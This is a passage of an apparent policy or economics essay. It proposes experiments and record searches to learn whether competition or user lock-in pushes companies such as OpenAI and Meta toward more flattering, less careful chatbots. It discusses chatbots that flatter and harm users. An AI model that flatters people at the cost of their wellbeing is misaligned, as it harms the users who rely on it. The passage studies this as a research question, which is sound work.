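To help distinguish the explanations, researchers could recruit 1,000 people who say that their chatbot is harming them and give half of them a free tool that moves their history to any other chatbot. If 10% of the people without the tool switched and 30% of those with it did, the difficulty of moving their history would be keeping about a fifth of the group on their current chatbot. The researchers would also have to test the chatbots people switched to. Easier switching would be a good remedy if most people moved to safer chatbots,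 but it would increase the pressure on careful companies if most moved to more flattering ones.

Company records could show which threat managers were responding to. If rivalry drove the design, we would expect to find that they made a chatbot warmer after a competitor gained users, or rejected a safer version because newcomers preferred a rival. If lock-in mattered more, we should find that they focused on existing customers, for example by testing which features made dissatisfied customers less likely to cancel. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI may obtain such records.

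The WhatsApp order also provides a natural experiment. Researchers could send the same test conversations to Meta's chatbot in Europe, where rivals are supposed to regain access, and in countries where Meta can still exclude them. If Meta's chatbot became more flattering in Europe than elsewhere as rivals returned, competition would be a likely cause. If it became more careful, that would suggest that excluding rivals had let Meta neglect safety. If nothing changed, the result would be hard to interpret, because Meta may use the same model everywhere.
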